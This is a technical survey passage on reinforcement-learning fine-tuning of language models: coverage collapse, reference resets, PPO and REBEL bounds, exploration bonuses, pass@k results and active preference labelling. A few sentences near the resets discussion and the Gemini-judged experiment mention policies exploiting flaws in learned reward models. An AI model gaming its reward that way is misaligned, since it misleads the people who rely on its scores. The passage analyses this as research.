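The aim is an algorithm whose numbers of samples and gradient steps are both polynomial in the base model's response coverage, C_base, in 1/ε and in the complexity of the policy class. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage-preserving*. Best-of-N already meets the sample requirement.

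### How the second-best response takes over

REINFORCE does not meet it. The counterexample has one prompt and three kinds of response:

| Response | Reward | Base model's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Second-best | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε useless ones | 0 | 1/2 in total |

C_base is 6, and Best-of-N would find the best response with more than 99% probability in 26 draws. Each response i has its own parameter θ_i, with π(i) proportional to exp(θ_i), so learning about one response cannot interfere with another. An exact gradient step changes each parameter by

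α · π(i) · (r(i) − average reward)

The factor π(i) causes the trouble. With ε = 0.01 and 100 useless responses, the second-best response has reward 0.97 and the average reward under the base model is 0.49. The first step raises the best response's parameter by 0.085α and the second-best's by 0.16α. The second-best response gets the larger increase, despite its lower reward, because it is twice as likely under the base model. This step makes it even more likely, so its parameter rises by more in the next one.

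Each useless response has a probability of only 0.5%, so its parameter barely changes. The useless responses lose probability mainly because the second-best response gains it, and the best response loses probability for the same reason. During this phase, the best response stays between a third and about four times as likely as all the useless ones together, so it also becomes rare as training makes them rare. Average reward rises at every step because a response with reward 0.97 is replacing responses with reward 0. Huang and colleagues call this *coverage collapse*.

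Once the second-best response dominates, the average reward is about 0.97, and the best response's parameter grows each step by only 0.03α times that response's probability. Recovery therefore takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the inverse of that probability. In an approximate solution of the update equations with ε = 0.01 and no KL penalty, the best response's probability falls to about 10^-13. Recovery then takes on the order of 10^15 steps at a learning rate of 1/5.

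The difficulty comes from the shape of the objective. More data would not help, because the gradients are already exact. For softmax policies, the shortfall in reward is at most a constant times the size of the gradient times the largest ratio of an optimal policy's probabilities to the current policy's. When that ratio is very large, the gradient can be almost zero even though the policy is far from optimal.

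### Why a penalty towards the base model is not enough

A KL penalty helps by raising the probability of any response that has become much rarer than under the base model, but the learner can use only a weak penalty. With a fixed reference, the regularised optimum makes the best response ½ · exp(3ε/β) times as likely as the second-best. To fall short by at most ε, the learner must produce the best response at least two thirds of the time, which makes it at least twice as likely as the second-best. So exp(3ε/β) must be at least 4, and β can be at most 3ε/ln 4, or about 0.022 for ε = 0.01.

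With this strongest permissible penalty, the same approximate calculation shows the best response's probability falling from 17% to about 0.25%. That is much milder than a fall to one in 10^13, but it gets worse quickly as ε shrinks. Without a penalty, the best response regains probability relative to the useless ones at a rate proportional to ε, so its probability can first shrink by a factor of e about 1/ε times. With a penalty, the upward pull on this probability strengthens as it falls, and the fall stops after about 1/√ε such reductions.

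Huang and colleagues' theorem makes this precise for any fixed penalty, including none, and any learning rate up to 1/5. Before REINFORCE can settle within ε of the highest reward, its response coverage must reach exp(c/√ε) for a constant c, and the number of steps is at least

exp(1/(4√ε)) / (630 · α · √ε)

With α = 1/5, the bound is about one step for ε = 0.01, about 680 for ε = 0.001 and about 57 billion for ε = 0.0001. The theorem is therefore informative only for very small ε, although the calculation without a penalty shows that the actual number of steps can be far higher than the bound.

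Collapse also does little harm in this example. A learner stuck on the second-best response loses only 3ε in reward, and many developers would accept 0.97 out of 1. Collapse would matter more if the gap were larger, as it is in the simulations below, or if the best response had value that the reward barely reflects.

### Resetting the reference

The remedy is to move the reference policy along with the learner. Huang and colleagues call the general scheme *approximate policy mirror descent* (APMD). Starting from the base model, it repeats two steps:

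1. Make the current policy π_t the new reference for the KL penalty.
2. Train for a while on the regularised objective, and take the result as π_{t+1}.

If the learner solved each round exactly, the new policy would be

π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

After t rounds, the factors multiply to give π_ref · exp(t·r/β), the optimal policy for a fixed reference and a penalty of β/t. This sequence of policies is the *mirror descent path*. Average reward and response coverage both improve in every round, and the shortfall after t rounds is at most β · log(C_base)/t.

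An exact round adds r(i)/β to each response's parameter, however rare the response is, while a REINFORCE step multiplies the change by the response's probability, π(i). Because exact rounds don't have this factor, the best response never loses probability relative to any other response on the mirror descent path.

With reference resets, the policy can keep improving under a strong penalty, because the penalty limits only how far the policy moves in one round. In the example with ε = 0.01, Huang and colleagues' recommended setting for PPO is β ≈ 1.39, which is 64 times the strongest penalty a fixed reference permits. At this setting, one exact round raises the probability of the best response from 16.7% to 22.6%. A fixed reference would allow no further improvement, but with resets the learner gets within ε of the highest reward after about 65 rounds.

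Resetting the reference after every gradient step would not work, however. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero when the policy equals the reference, so the method would reduce to plain REINFORCE. The penalty starts to correct the imbalance between common and rare responses only once the policy has moved away from the reference.

### How accurate each round must be

Real training only approximates each round, and the errors could accumulate. A round with KL error e lowers the square root of the best response's probability by at most √e compared with an exact round. Over T rounds the total loss is at most T√e, so the errors cannot eliminate the best response if T√e is small compared with the square root of its initial probability. This is why the permitted error shrinks as T² and C_base grow.

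The central theorem requires each round to end within

1 / (64 · C_base · T² · log(eT))

of its target in KL divergence. The final policy then falls short by at most β · log(2·C_base)/T. For most prompts, every policy along the way also gives an optimal response at least half as often as the base model.

For the example, the theorem asks for 347 rounds and an error of at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in each. "Most prompts" means at least 81% of them for this number of rounds, and the share approaches 100% only very slowly as T grows. (The example has only one prompt, so there the guarantee must hold for it.)

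### PPO without clipping, and what clipping adds

REINFORCE needs fresh samples for every gradient step. PPO and GRPO usually take several steps on one batch. They correct for the change in policy by multiplying each response's contribution by an *importance weight*, π(y|x)/π_t(y|x). Huang and colleagues first analyse a simplified PPO that has these weights, a KL penalty and reference resets, but not PPO's usual clipping.

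For linear softmax policies, let B be the maximum feature length times the length of the reward's parameter vector. With β = B, the algorithm needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

C_base · B³/ε³ gradient steps and C_base · B³ · (d + log(1/δ))/ε³ samples.

The cubic dependence on B/ε comes from the accuracy requirement. The learner needs about B/ε rounds. Each round takes about C_base · (B/ε)² gradient steps, because the number of steps is inversely proportional to the permitted error. Multiplying the two gives a bound of about C_base · (B/ε)³ steps.

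In the example with ε = 0.01, this is about 16 million steps. The theorem for REINFORCE guarantees only that REINFORCE needs more than about one step, so the two bounds show an advantage for resets only when ε is below about 0.00006. They establish an exponential separation as ε shrinks, but they don't determine which method is faster at ordinary levels of accuracy.

*Clipping* limits how much a response can contribute once its importance weight leaves a chosen interval. PPO introduced it as an alternative to a KL penalty, but this analysis uses it alongside a strong penalty. For linear softmax policies, the penalty already keeps the weights bounded, so clipping at suitably wide thresholds changes nothing. For other policy classes, the weights may become very large, and clipping keeps a few extreme ones from dominating the batch. With clipping, the required batch size depends on the thresholds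 rather than on the largest weight.

The right clipping interval depends on the penalty. Huang and colleagues clip between exp(−2R_max/β) and exp(2R_max/β), the narrowest interval guaranteed not to clip the round's target. This interval is 0.14 to 7.4 when β = R_max, and 0.82 to 1.22 when β = 10 · R_max. Their result for general policy classes bounds only the number of samples. It assumes that the learner can solve each clipped problem accurately, which may be hard because clipping puts kinks in the objective. It is not yet known whether clipping alone could preserve coverage.

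### Squared-loss methods

A second group of algorithms turns each round into a regression problem. Rearranging the formula for an exact round gives

β · log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] = r(x,y) − b(x)

where b(x) is the normalizing term. The learner can fit the left side to the right by least squares, and since π_t is in the denominator, the reset is built in. There is no separate KL term. The difficulty is that b(x) is unknown, and the methods differ in how they deal with it.

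Moonshot AI trains its Kimi language models using the average reward of several responses in place of b(x). The average is always slightly too low. If two equally likely responses have rewards 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, but the true b(x) is 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.5125 for β = 10. A stronger penalty therefore reduces the bias but requires more rounds. In return, the loss becomes convex for linear softmax policies. A variant estimates b(x) itself, using a number of extra responses per prompt that grows as 1/ε.

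REBEL, described earlier, fits differences between two responses, so b(x) cancels. If both responses come from the current policy, its loss is unbiased and convex.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and writing C for C_base, Huang and colleagues obtain these bounds:

| Method, with resets | Gradient steps | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without clipping | C·B³/ε³ | d·C·B³/ε³ |
| Kimi-style, average reward | C^(5/4)·B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) | d·C^(5/4)·B^(7/2)/ε^(7/2) |
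| Kimi-style, estimated b(x) | C·B³/ε³ | d·C^(3/2)·B⁴/ε⁴ |
| REBEL, both responses from the current policy | C·B³/ε³ | C·B³/ε³ |

REBEL has the best guarantee, but all four guarantees are upper bounds, so the ranking may reflect the proofs as much as the algorithms. They all assume exact scores, linear rewards and fixed features. They also treat each response as a single unit, whereas developers often apply importance weights and clipping to individual tokens.

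### Simulations and practical advice

Huang and colleagues illustrate the theory on a version of the example with a larger gap. The best response has reward 1 and starts with probability 1/16, the second-best has reward 0.8 and starts with probability 1/3, and 100 useless responses share the remaining probability. All runs use exact gradients and a learning rate of 1. REINFORCE with a weak fixed penalty first reached an average reward of 0.99 after 7,364 steps. PPO took 2,911 steps with reference resets every 100 steps, and 520 with resets every 10.

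Resets made training up to 14 times faster here, a smaller gain than one might expect from the exponential separation. The faster of the two schedules solved each round less thoroughly, so the theorem's accuracy requirement is probably much stricter than a problem like this needs.

They advise treating each round as a local improvement on the reference, with a strong penalty and enough gradient steps to get reasonably close to the target. Common practice is to take one to four steps per batch and either leave out the penalty or set it as if the reference were fixed. They also suggest tuning the clipping thresholds, batch size and number of steps together with β.

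Several developers already reset the reference for practical reasons. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one training run sharply lowered scores on Codeforces programming problems, and in other cases progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. The developers restored stability by resetting the reference policy and the optimiser's internal state together, so the result doesn't show how much the new reference contributed.

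Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, provide a more direct test. They trained four models to summarise Reddit posts using GRPO, with either a fixed reference or periodic resets, and had a separate reward model compare the summaries with reference ones:

| Model | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, resets |
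|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, resets gave no consistent benefit. The smallest model scored 17.4% with resets and 16.9% without them, but the largest scored 49.2% with resets and 52.8% without them.

On the summarisation task, no fixed penalty that Ackermann and colleagues tried for Pythia 1B matched resets. If only the target mattered, weakening a fixed penalty should work as well as resetting, so the route the policy takes must also matter.

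That fits coverage collapse, but Ackermann and colleagues argue instead that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions of the objective, where the learned reward model makes fewer mistakes. In their measurements, the reward model's error fell as the gradients shrank. The experiments did not track the probability of the best responses, so they don't distinguish between the two explanations. The theory also assumes that the reward is correct. With a flawed reward model, a fixed reference limits how far the policy can drift towards responses the reward model overrates, and repeated resets remove that limit.

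### Coverage paid for in labels

All the coverage-preserving methods above score every response they sample, including the extra ones that Kimi-style methods use to estimate b(x). Reusing a batch reduces the number of samples, but each sample still needs a label, so T_data equals T_comp and both grow at least in proportion to C_base. For the example with ε = 0.01 and 102 parameters, the PPO bound is about 1.7 billion scores.

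SpannerSampling's filter keeps coverage out of its label count. A policy-gradient learner makes no such selection.

### On-policy DPO beside policy gradient

REINFORCE can lose coverage even with exact gradients, while Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy DPO improves its coverage in every round once its batches are large enough. Both methods use linear softmax policies and sample from the current policy. The results are compatible because the two learners have different capabilities and objectives.

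Kim and colleagues' learner fully minimises its loss in each round, so a rare response in the batch can greatly change the fitted policy. REINFORCE moves a rare response's parameter only in proportion to that response's probability. A large batch makes this movement less noisy but no faster.

The two analyses also define coverage differently. Kim and colleagues' measure is based on feature variance, so a pair of mediocre responses can count if it is informative about θ. Response coverage counts only optimal responses. In the counterexample, every response has its own parameter, so no other response carries information about the best one.

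Kim and colleagues' theorem also gives only a weak guarantee on that example. The required batch size grows as 1/λ, where λ is the smallest feature variance under the optimal policy. With ε = 0.01 and the strongest fixed penalty allowed, the optimal policy gives each useless response a probability of about 10⁻²², and λ is about as small.

The objectives also differ. Kim and colleagues want the optimal policy for one fixed β, so they object to resets, which drive the policy towards the highest-reward response alone. Huang and colleagues want the policy to concentrate on that response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, exact rounds keep them in the same proportions as in the base model. A developer who values the variety that a fixed penalty preserves would have to stop after a chosen number of rounds or correct for the moving reference.

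Huang and colleagues warn that online DPO with a fixed reference is prone to coverage collapse, because its squared-loss version has the same optimum as the objective in their lower bound. This is plausible for a learner that takes a few gradient steps per batch, but they do not prove it. Their theorem covers only gradient ascent on the reward, and two losses with the same optimum can still be very different to minimise.

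## Exploration tested on language models

SpannerSampling needs fewer labels because it examines an answer's features before requesting a score. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues tested a simplified version of this idea, an algorithm called RepExp, on real language models.

### Picking answers before checking them

For each question, the model writes a large pool of answers, usually 6,400. RepExp describes each answer by the model's last-layer hidden states, the internal activations from which the model computes its next token. It averages them over the whole answer and compresses the result to a list h of 512 numbers. The first pick is random. After that, RepExp always picks the answer with the largest bonus

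hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

and a verifier checks only the picked answers. The bonus is the square of SpannerSampling's uncertainty u, with Σ built from the answers picked so far instead of from labelled pairs, so it is small for any answer that resembles an earlier pick.

Tuyls and colleagues compared this with random picks from the same pool, counting how many answers the verifier had to check before it found a correct one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, verifier efficiency improved by more than 50% on GSM8K, MATH (high-school competition problems), MBPP+ (short Python tasks) and Game-of-24 (making 24 from four numbers). The gains were largest on hard questions. On the hardest Game-of-24 questions, the verifier had to check about a third as many of Phi-4's answers.

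Weak models gained little from RepExp, which sometimes made Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct worse. RepExp also did not help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being right.

All of these gains are reductions in labels, and they require a lot of sampling. Suppose random picking needs 100 checks on average and RepExp needs 50. A developer who samples one answer at a time and stops at the first correct one generates about 100 answers, whereas RepExp generates 6,400. RepExp therefore saves 50 checks but generates 6,300 extra answers, so it saves money only if a check costs more than 126 times as much as an answer. Tuyls and colleagues recommend the method for cases where checking is expensive.

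Checking a protein design properly requires laboratory work. In an experiment with RepExp, a generative model produced 2,048 sequences for each of 214 lengths, and a structure predictor replaced the laboratory checks. RepExp needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible sequence, compared with 240.3 for random picking.

A variant avoids the need for a pool by adding a similar bonus to each token's score as the model generates text. On 200 hard MATH questions, this variant solved fewer than ordinary sampling at small budgets and overtook ordinary sampling only after 512 to 640 attempts. It also needs at least one extra pass through the model per token.

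### How much of the spanner survives

RepExp keeps the spanner's measure of novelty and its filter, but most of what the proof needs is gone.

SpannerSampling uses one matrix Σ for all prompts, so a direction covered on one prompt needs no label on the next, while RepExp starts over with each prompt. RepExp also has no threshold below which it stops collecting labels, and its pool has a fixed size, whereas the theorem needs the number of draws to grow with the coverage coefficient. It doesn't fit a reward function to the labels, so it has no second phase and no bound on the final policy's shortfall.

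Even the cap on the size of a spanner is of little use here, because with 512 features the first 512 picks could all point in different directions, and most questions need far fewer checks than that. RepExp therefore assumes that correct answers differ from the common wrong ones in the model's hidden states. The results suggest that this is a good assumption for strong models.

### The same bonus during training

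Tuyls and colleagues also added the bonus to the reward in GRPO, computing it within each group of answers to the same prompt. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and measured *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Compared with the original model, plain GRPO raised pass@k for small k but lowered it for large k. With the bonus, pass@k for large k matched or exceeded the original model's.

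On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO model did in 256. A rival method, which gives larger rewards to correct answers that the model was unlikely to produce, did slightly better with fewer than 64 attempts. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Tuyls and colleagues used the same 30 for validation and testing.

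The training version resembles a spanner much less than the selection version does. Like ordinary GRPO, it scores every answer it samples, and its exploration is proper. Tuyls and colleagues also switched the bonus off whenever all the answers in a group were wrong, because using it there hurt performance. So the bonus doesn't directly help the model find a first correct answer, which is the hard part in the theory, but it does stop training from discarding variety the model already had.

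### Rewarding rare final answers

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) studies how models lose this variety during training. It treats a GRPO run as a way of drawing samples and compares it with drawing the same number from the model before GRPO training. The experiments use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base on questions from MATH and the harder DAPO dataset.

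The model being trained solved new questions faster at first, then slowed down. By the end, it had solved fewer of its training questions than the base model did with equal sampling.

Song and colleagues found that the model trained with GRPO gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the base model did. GRPO gets no reward signal from a question until it samples a correct answer, so this drop must come from training on other questions. As the model settled on answers to the questions it could solve, it also became less varied on the rest. This is a second way to lose coverage, because the collapse described in the previous section needs only one prompt.

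Their remedy counts final answers instead of whole responses. A question has an astronomical number of possible solutions, but the base models gave fewer than 50 different final answers on average. An answer a that has appeared N times for a question earns a bonus of

min{1, 1/√N}

A bonus for rarely seen answers helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. A version called UCB-Con subtracts a constant from the bonus to penalise familiar answers. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus turns negative once an answer has appeared more than four times. Another version, Batch, ignores earlier answers and penalises repeats within the current group.

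At the best checkpoint of each run, UCB-Con had a higher pass@1 than plain GRPO in all four combinations of model and training set, by 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. For pass@32, the stage of training mattered more than the bonus:

| Model and training set | GRPO, best checkpoint | GRPO, final | Batch, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 46.5% | 39.5% | 42.6% |
| Llama, DAPO | 47.4% | 36.2% | 41.0% |
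| Qwen, MATH | 63.4% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, DAPO | 62.7% | 58.0% | 59.4% |

Batch slowed the loss of variety, but stopping plain GRPO at the right moment would have preserved more of it. (That moment is easier to find in hindsight.)

Song and colleagues also analyse a simplified problem in which K possible responses lead to only m different answers. They prove that m alone doesn't generally determine how many attempts a learner needs. If s of the K responses lead to the best answer, the learner may need about K/s attempts to find one, as in the hidden-answer problem. For the number of attempts to depend on m alone, seeing one response must teach the learner about the others with the same answer. For example, if the best answer has a probability of one in a million and the learner can already rule out 99% of all responses as leading to known wrong answers, the expected number of attempts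 falls from a million to 10,000.

### Does training go beyond the base model?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started much of the debate about pass@k with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and visual reasoning, using Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

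A model can guess a correct number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. The base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

Yue and colleagues trained models with six methods, including PPO and GRPO, and the choice of method made little difference. On problems like those in training, the base model's pass@256 exceeded the trained model's pass@1 by between 42.6 and 43.9 points for every method. None of the six adds a bonus for unfamiliar answers. In a separate test, a light KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This suggests that not every KL penalty protects coverage, though they tried only one setting.

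Later work finds the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. With a limit of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from whether the model finished its answer within that limit. Solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points. Eight attempts is few, so even that figure probably overstates what training added.

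In the theory, the optimal regularised policy is always a reweighted base model, so training cannot go "beyond" the base model by producing responses to which the base model gives zero probability. But a language model gives almost every text some probability, so reweighting can still bring an enormous gain in ability, such as raising the probability of a correct proof from one in a billion to one in two. Pass@k can test whether answers that were out of reach at a particular sampling budget become common after training.

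Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that RL can raise or lower a model's coverage. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems, with 200 steps of GRPO and about 1.6 million scored answers per run. Pass@1024 usually fell on mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen model rarely solved before this training, the model's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, coverage rose or fell depending on whether the training data included code.

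They also used a language model to sort solutions by strategy. The number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that none of the base model's 16 answers had used. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

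### A theorem about finite sampling budgets

Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a model that picks a strategy and then writes an answer, using a linear softmax policy for each step. For the theorem on coverage, they assume that an answer is correct whenever its strategy is valid and that the features of different training prompts are orthogonal. They also take the limit as the KL penalty goes to zero.

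Let N be the number of attempts and α a share of the prompts, with N greater than ln(4/α). Theorem 5.1 gives two sufficient conditions:

- The base model's pass@N is higher by more than α/2 if training removes every valid strategy on at least a share α of prompts, and the base model's success rate is at or below ln(4/α)/N on at most a share α/4.
- The trained model's pass@N is higher by more than α/4 if the base model's success rate is at most 1/(4N) on at least a share α of prompts, and the trained model's is at or below ln(4/α)/N on at most a share α/4.

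The proof uses the fact that a model with a success rate above ln(4/α)/N fails N times in a row with probability less than α/4. In the first case, the base model therefore solves at least (1 − α/4)² of the prompts, which is more than 1 − α/2, while the trained model solves at most 1 − α. The second case works the same way.

With N = 1,024 and α = 0.2, the two thresholds are success rates of 0.29% and 0.024%. Prompts with success rates near or below these thresholds determine which model has better coverage at 1,024 attempts but contribute almost nothing to pass@1, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly argues that losses should occur on prompts where the base model rarely succeeds, because training can make the model settle on a wrong approach before it has sampled a right one.

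The theorem illustrates this mechanism but does not apply to the BoxNet result. Its second condition implies a pass@N of at least 56% after training, even with α = 1, but the Qwen model reached 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also measured total compute in GPU-hours. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and used them to predict results up to step 350. The predictions were good for mathematics and less reliable for code and planning.

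### Label savings in preference training

The largest reported saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on pairwise preferences. They attached 100 small networks to the reward model and used the disagreement among them to measure uncertainty. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, and the learner requests a label for the pair on which the networks disagree most about which response would win. Dwaracherla and colleagues (2024) had used uncertainty to improve only the reward model and left the language model fixed.

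With fewer than 20,000 labels, the new method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. It seems to have needed no more sampled responses than the offline method. For each label, it draws 16 responses to choose from and another 16 to update the policy, or 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels. The offline method draws about four per label, or 800,000 in total.

Only part of the tenfold saving comes from active selection. The offline baseline also lacks online updates and a small positive term that Asghari and colleagues add to each training signal to keep performance from collapsing. Online training with randomly chosen pairs clearly beat offline training, and active selection added a further gain. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the labels and was also used to compute the final win rates, so the test would miss any flaw in that model that the policy had learned to exploit. Asghari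 and colleagues also project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no such benefit for online DPO. The study compared active and random selection using the same number of labels, testing four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Active selection did not consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was stability. With one judge, Gemma-2B's scores on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection, with huge variation between runs, but hardly fell under active selection.

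The two methods choose very different pairs. Oh and colleagues first select the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. The labels on these pairs should usually confirm what the policy already predicts. Asghari and colleagues choose pairs whose outcome is uncertain, which is closer to a spanner. The negative result is therefore good evidence against one selection rule, but weaker evidence against active selection in general.

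In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that even classical criteria such as G-optimal design suit preference data poorly. They prove a bound on the number of labels needed that adapts to the difficulty of the problem, and report that their method uses labels more efficiently than existing methods on real preference datasets.

### Improving coverage before reinforcement learning

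If reinforcement learning mostly reweights answers the base model can already produce, a developer might do better to improve the base model first. The most direct evidence comes from distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model at every k they plotted. In slides on this work, they suggest adding diversity through pretraining or finetuning before reinforcement learning.

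*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) cites several studies that found mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, to be important. It also notes that reinforcement learning works less well on Llama than on Qwen models, which would make sense if their coverage differs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum instead, because problems the model never solves provide no reward to learn from.

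Imitation can also weaken a model's existing abilities. Cheng and colleagues finetuned their two models on 40,000 solutions from Qwen3-32B. The Gemma model got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. The Qwen model, whose style was closer to Qwen3-32B's, improved on some of these tasks and got worse on others.

### Estimates of coverage

None of these experiments estimated the coverage coefficient C_cov. They differ in what they counted and in how close they came to measuring coverage:

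| Experiment | Cost measured | Evidence on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tuyls and colleagues, selection | Labels | Share of correct answers in each pool |
| Tuyls and colleagues, training | Attempts at test time | Pass@k up to 256 |
| Song and colleagues | Samples, all labelled | Pass@k and distinct answers |
| Yue and colleagues | Attempts at test time | Pass@k up to 1,024 |
| Yang | Tokens per answer | Problems unsolved in eight attempts |
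| Cheng and colleagues | Attempts and GPU-hours | Pass@1024; assumed in the theorem |
| Asghari and colleagues | Labels | None |
| Oh and colleagues | Running time at equal labels | None |

RepExp's random baseline comes closest to an estimate of response coverage. The baseline's average number of checks over all questions equals the response coverage, except that the pool size caps the number of checks for very hard questions. For the protein model, the average is about 240 checks.

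Pass@k gives a lower bound on response coverage. The Qwen base model failed to solve 66% of the BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts each, so its response coverage must be at least 1,024/ln(1/0.66), or about 2,500. The true value is probably much higher. If every problem were equally hard, a response coverage of 2,500 would mean a pass@1 of 0.04%, but the measured pass@1 was 3.8%. Some problems must therefore be fairly easy, and the rest harder than the bound suggests.

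The coverage coefficient C_cov is harder to estimate because it is a maximum over prompts. If a model fails a problem 1,024 times in a row, its success rate is probably below 0.3%, so for small β, C_cov is probably at least about 340. The failed attempts don't give an upper bound, so only the cap exp(R_max/β) remains. Song and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.001. This isn't exactly β because GRPO rescales the rewards, but if it were, the cap would be about 10^434.
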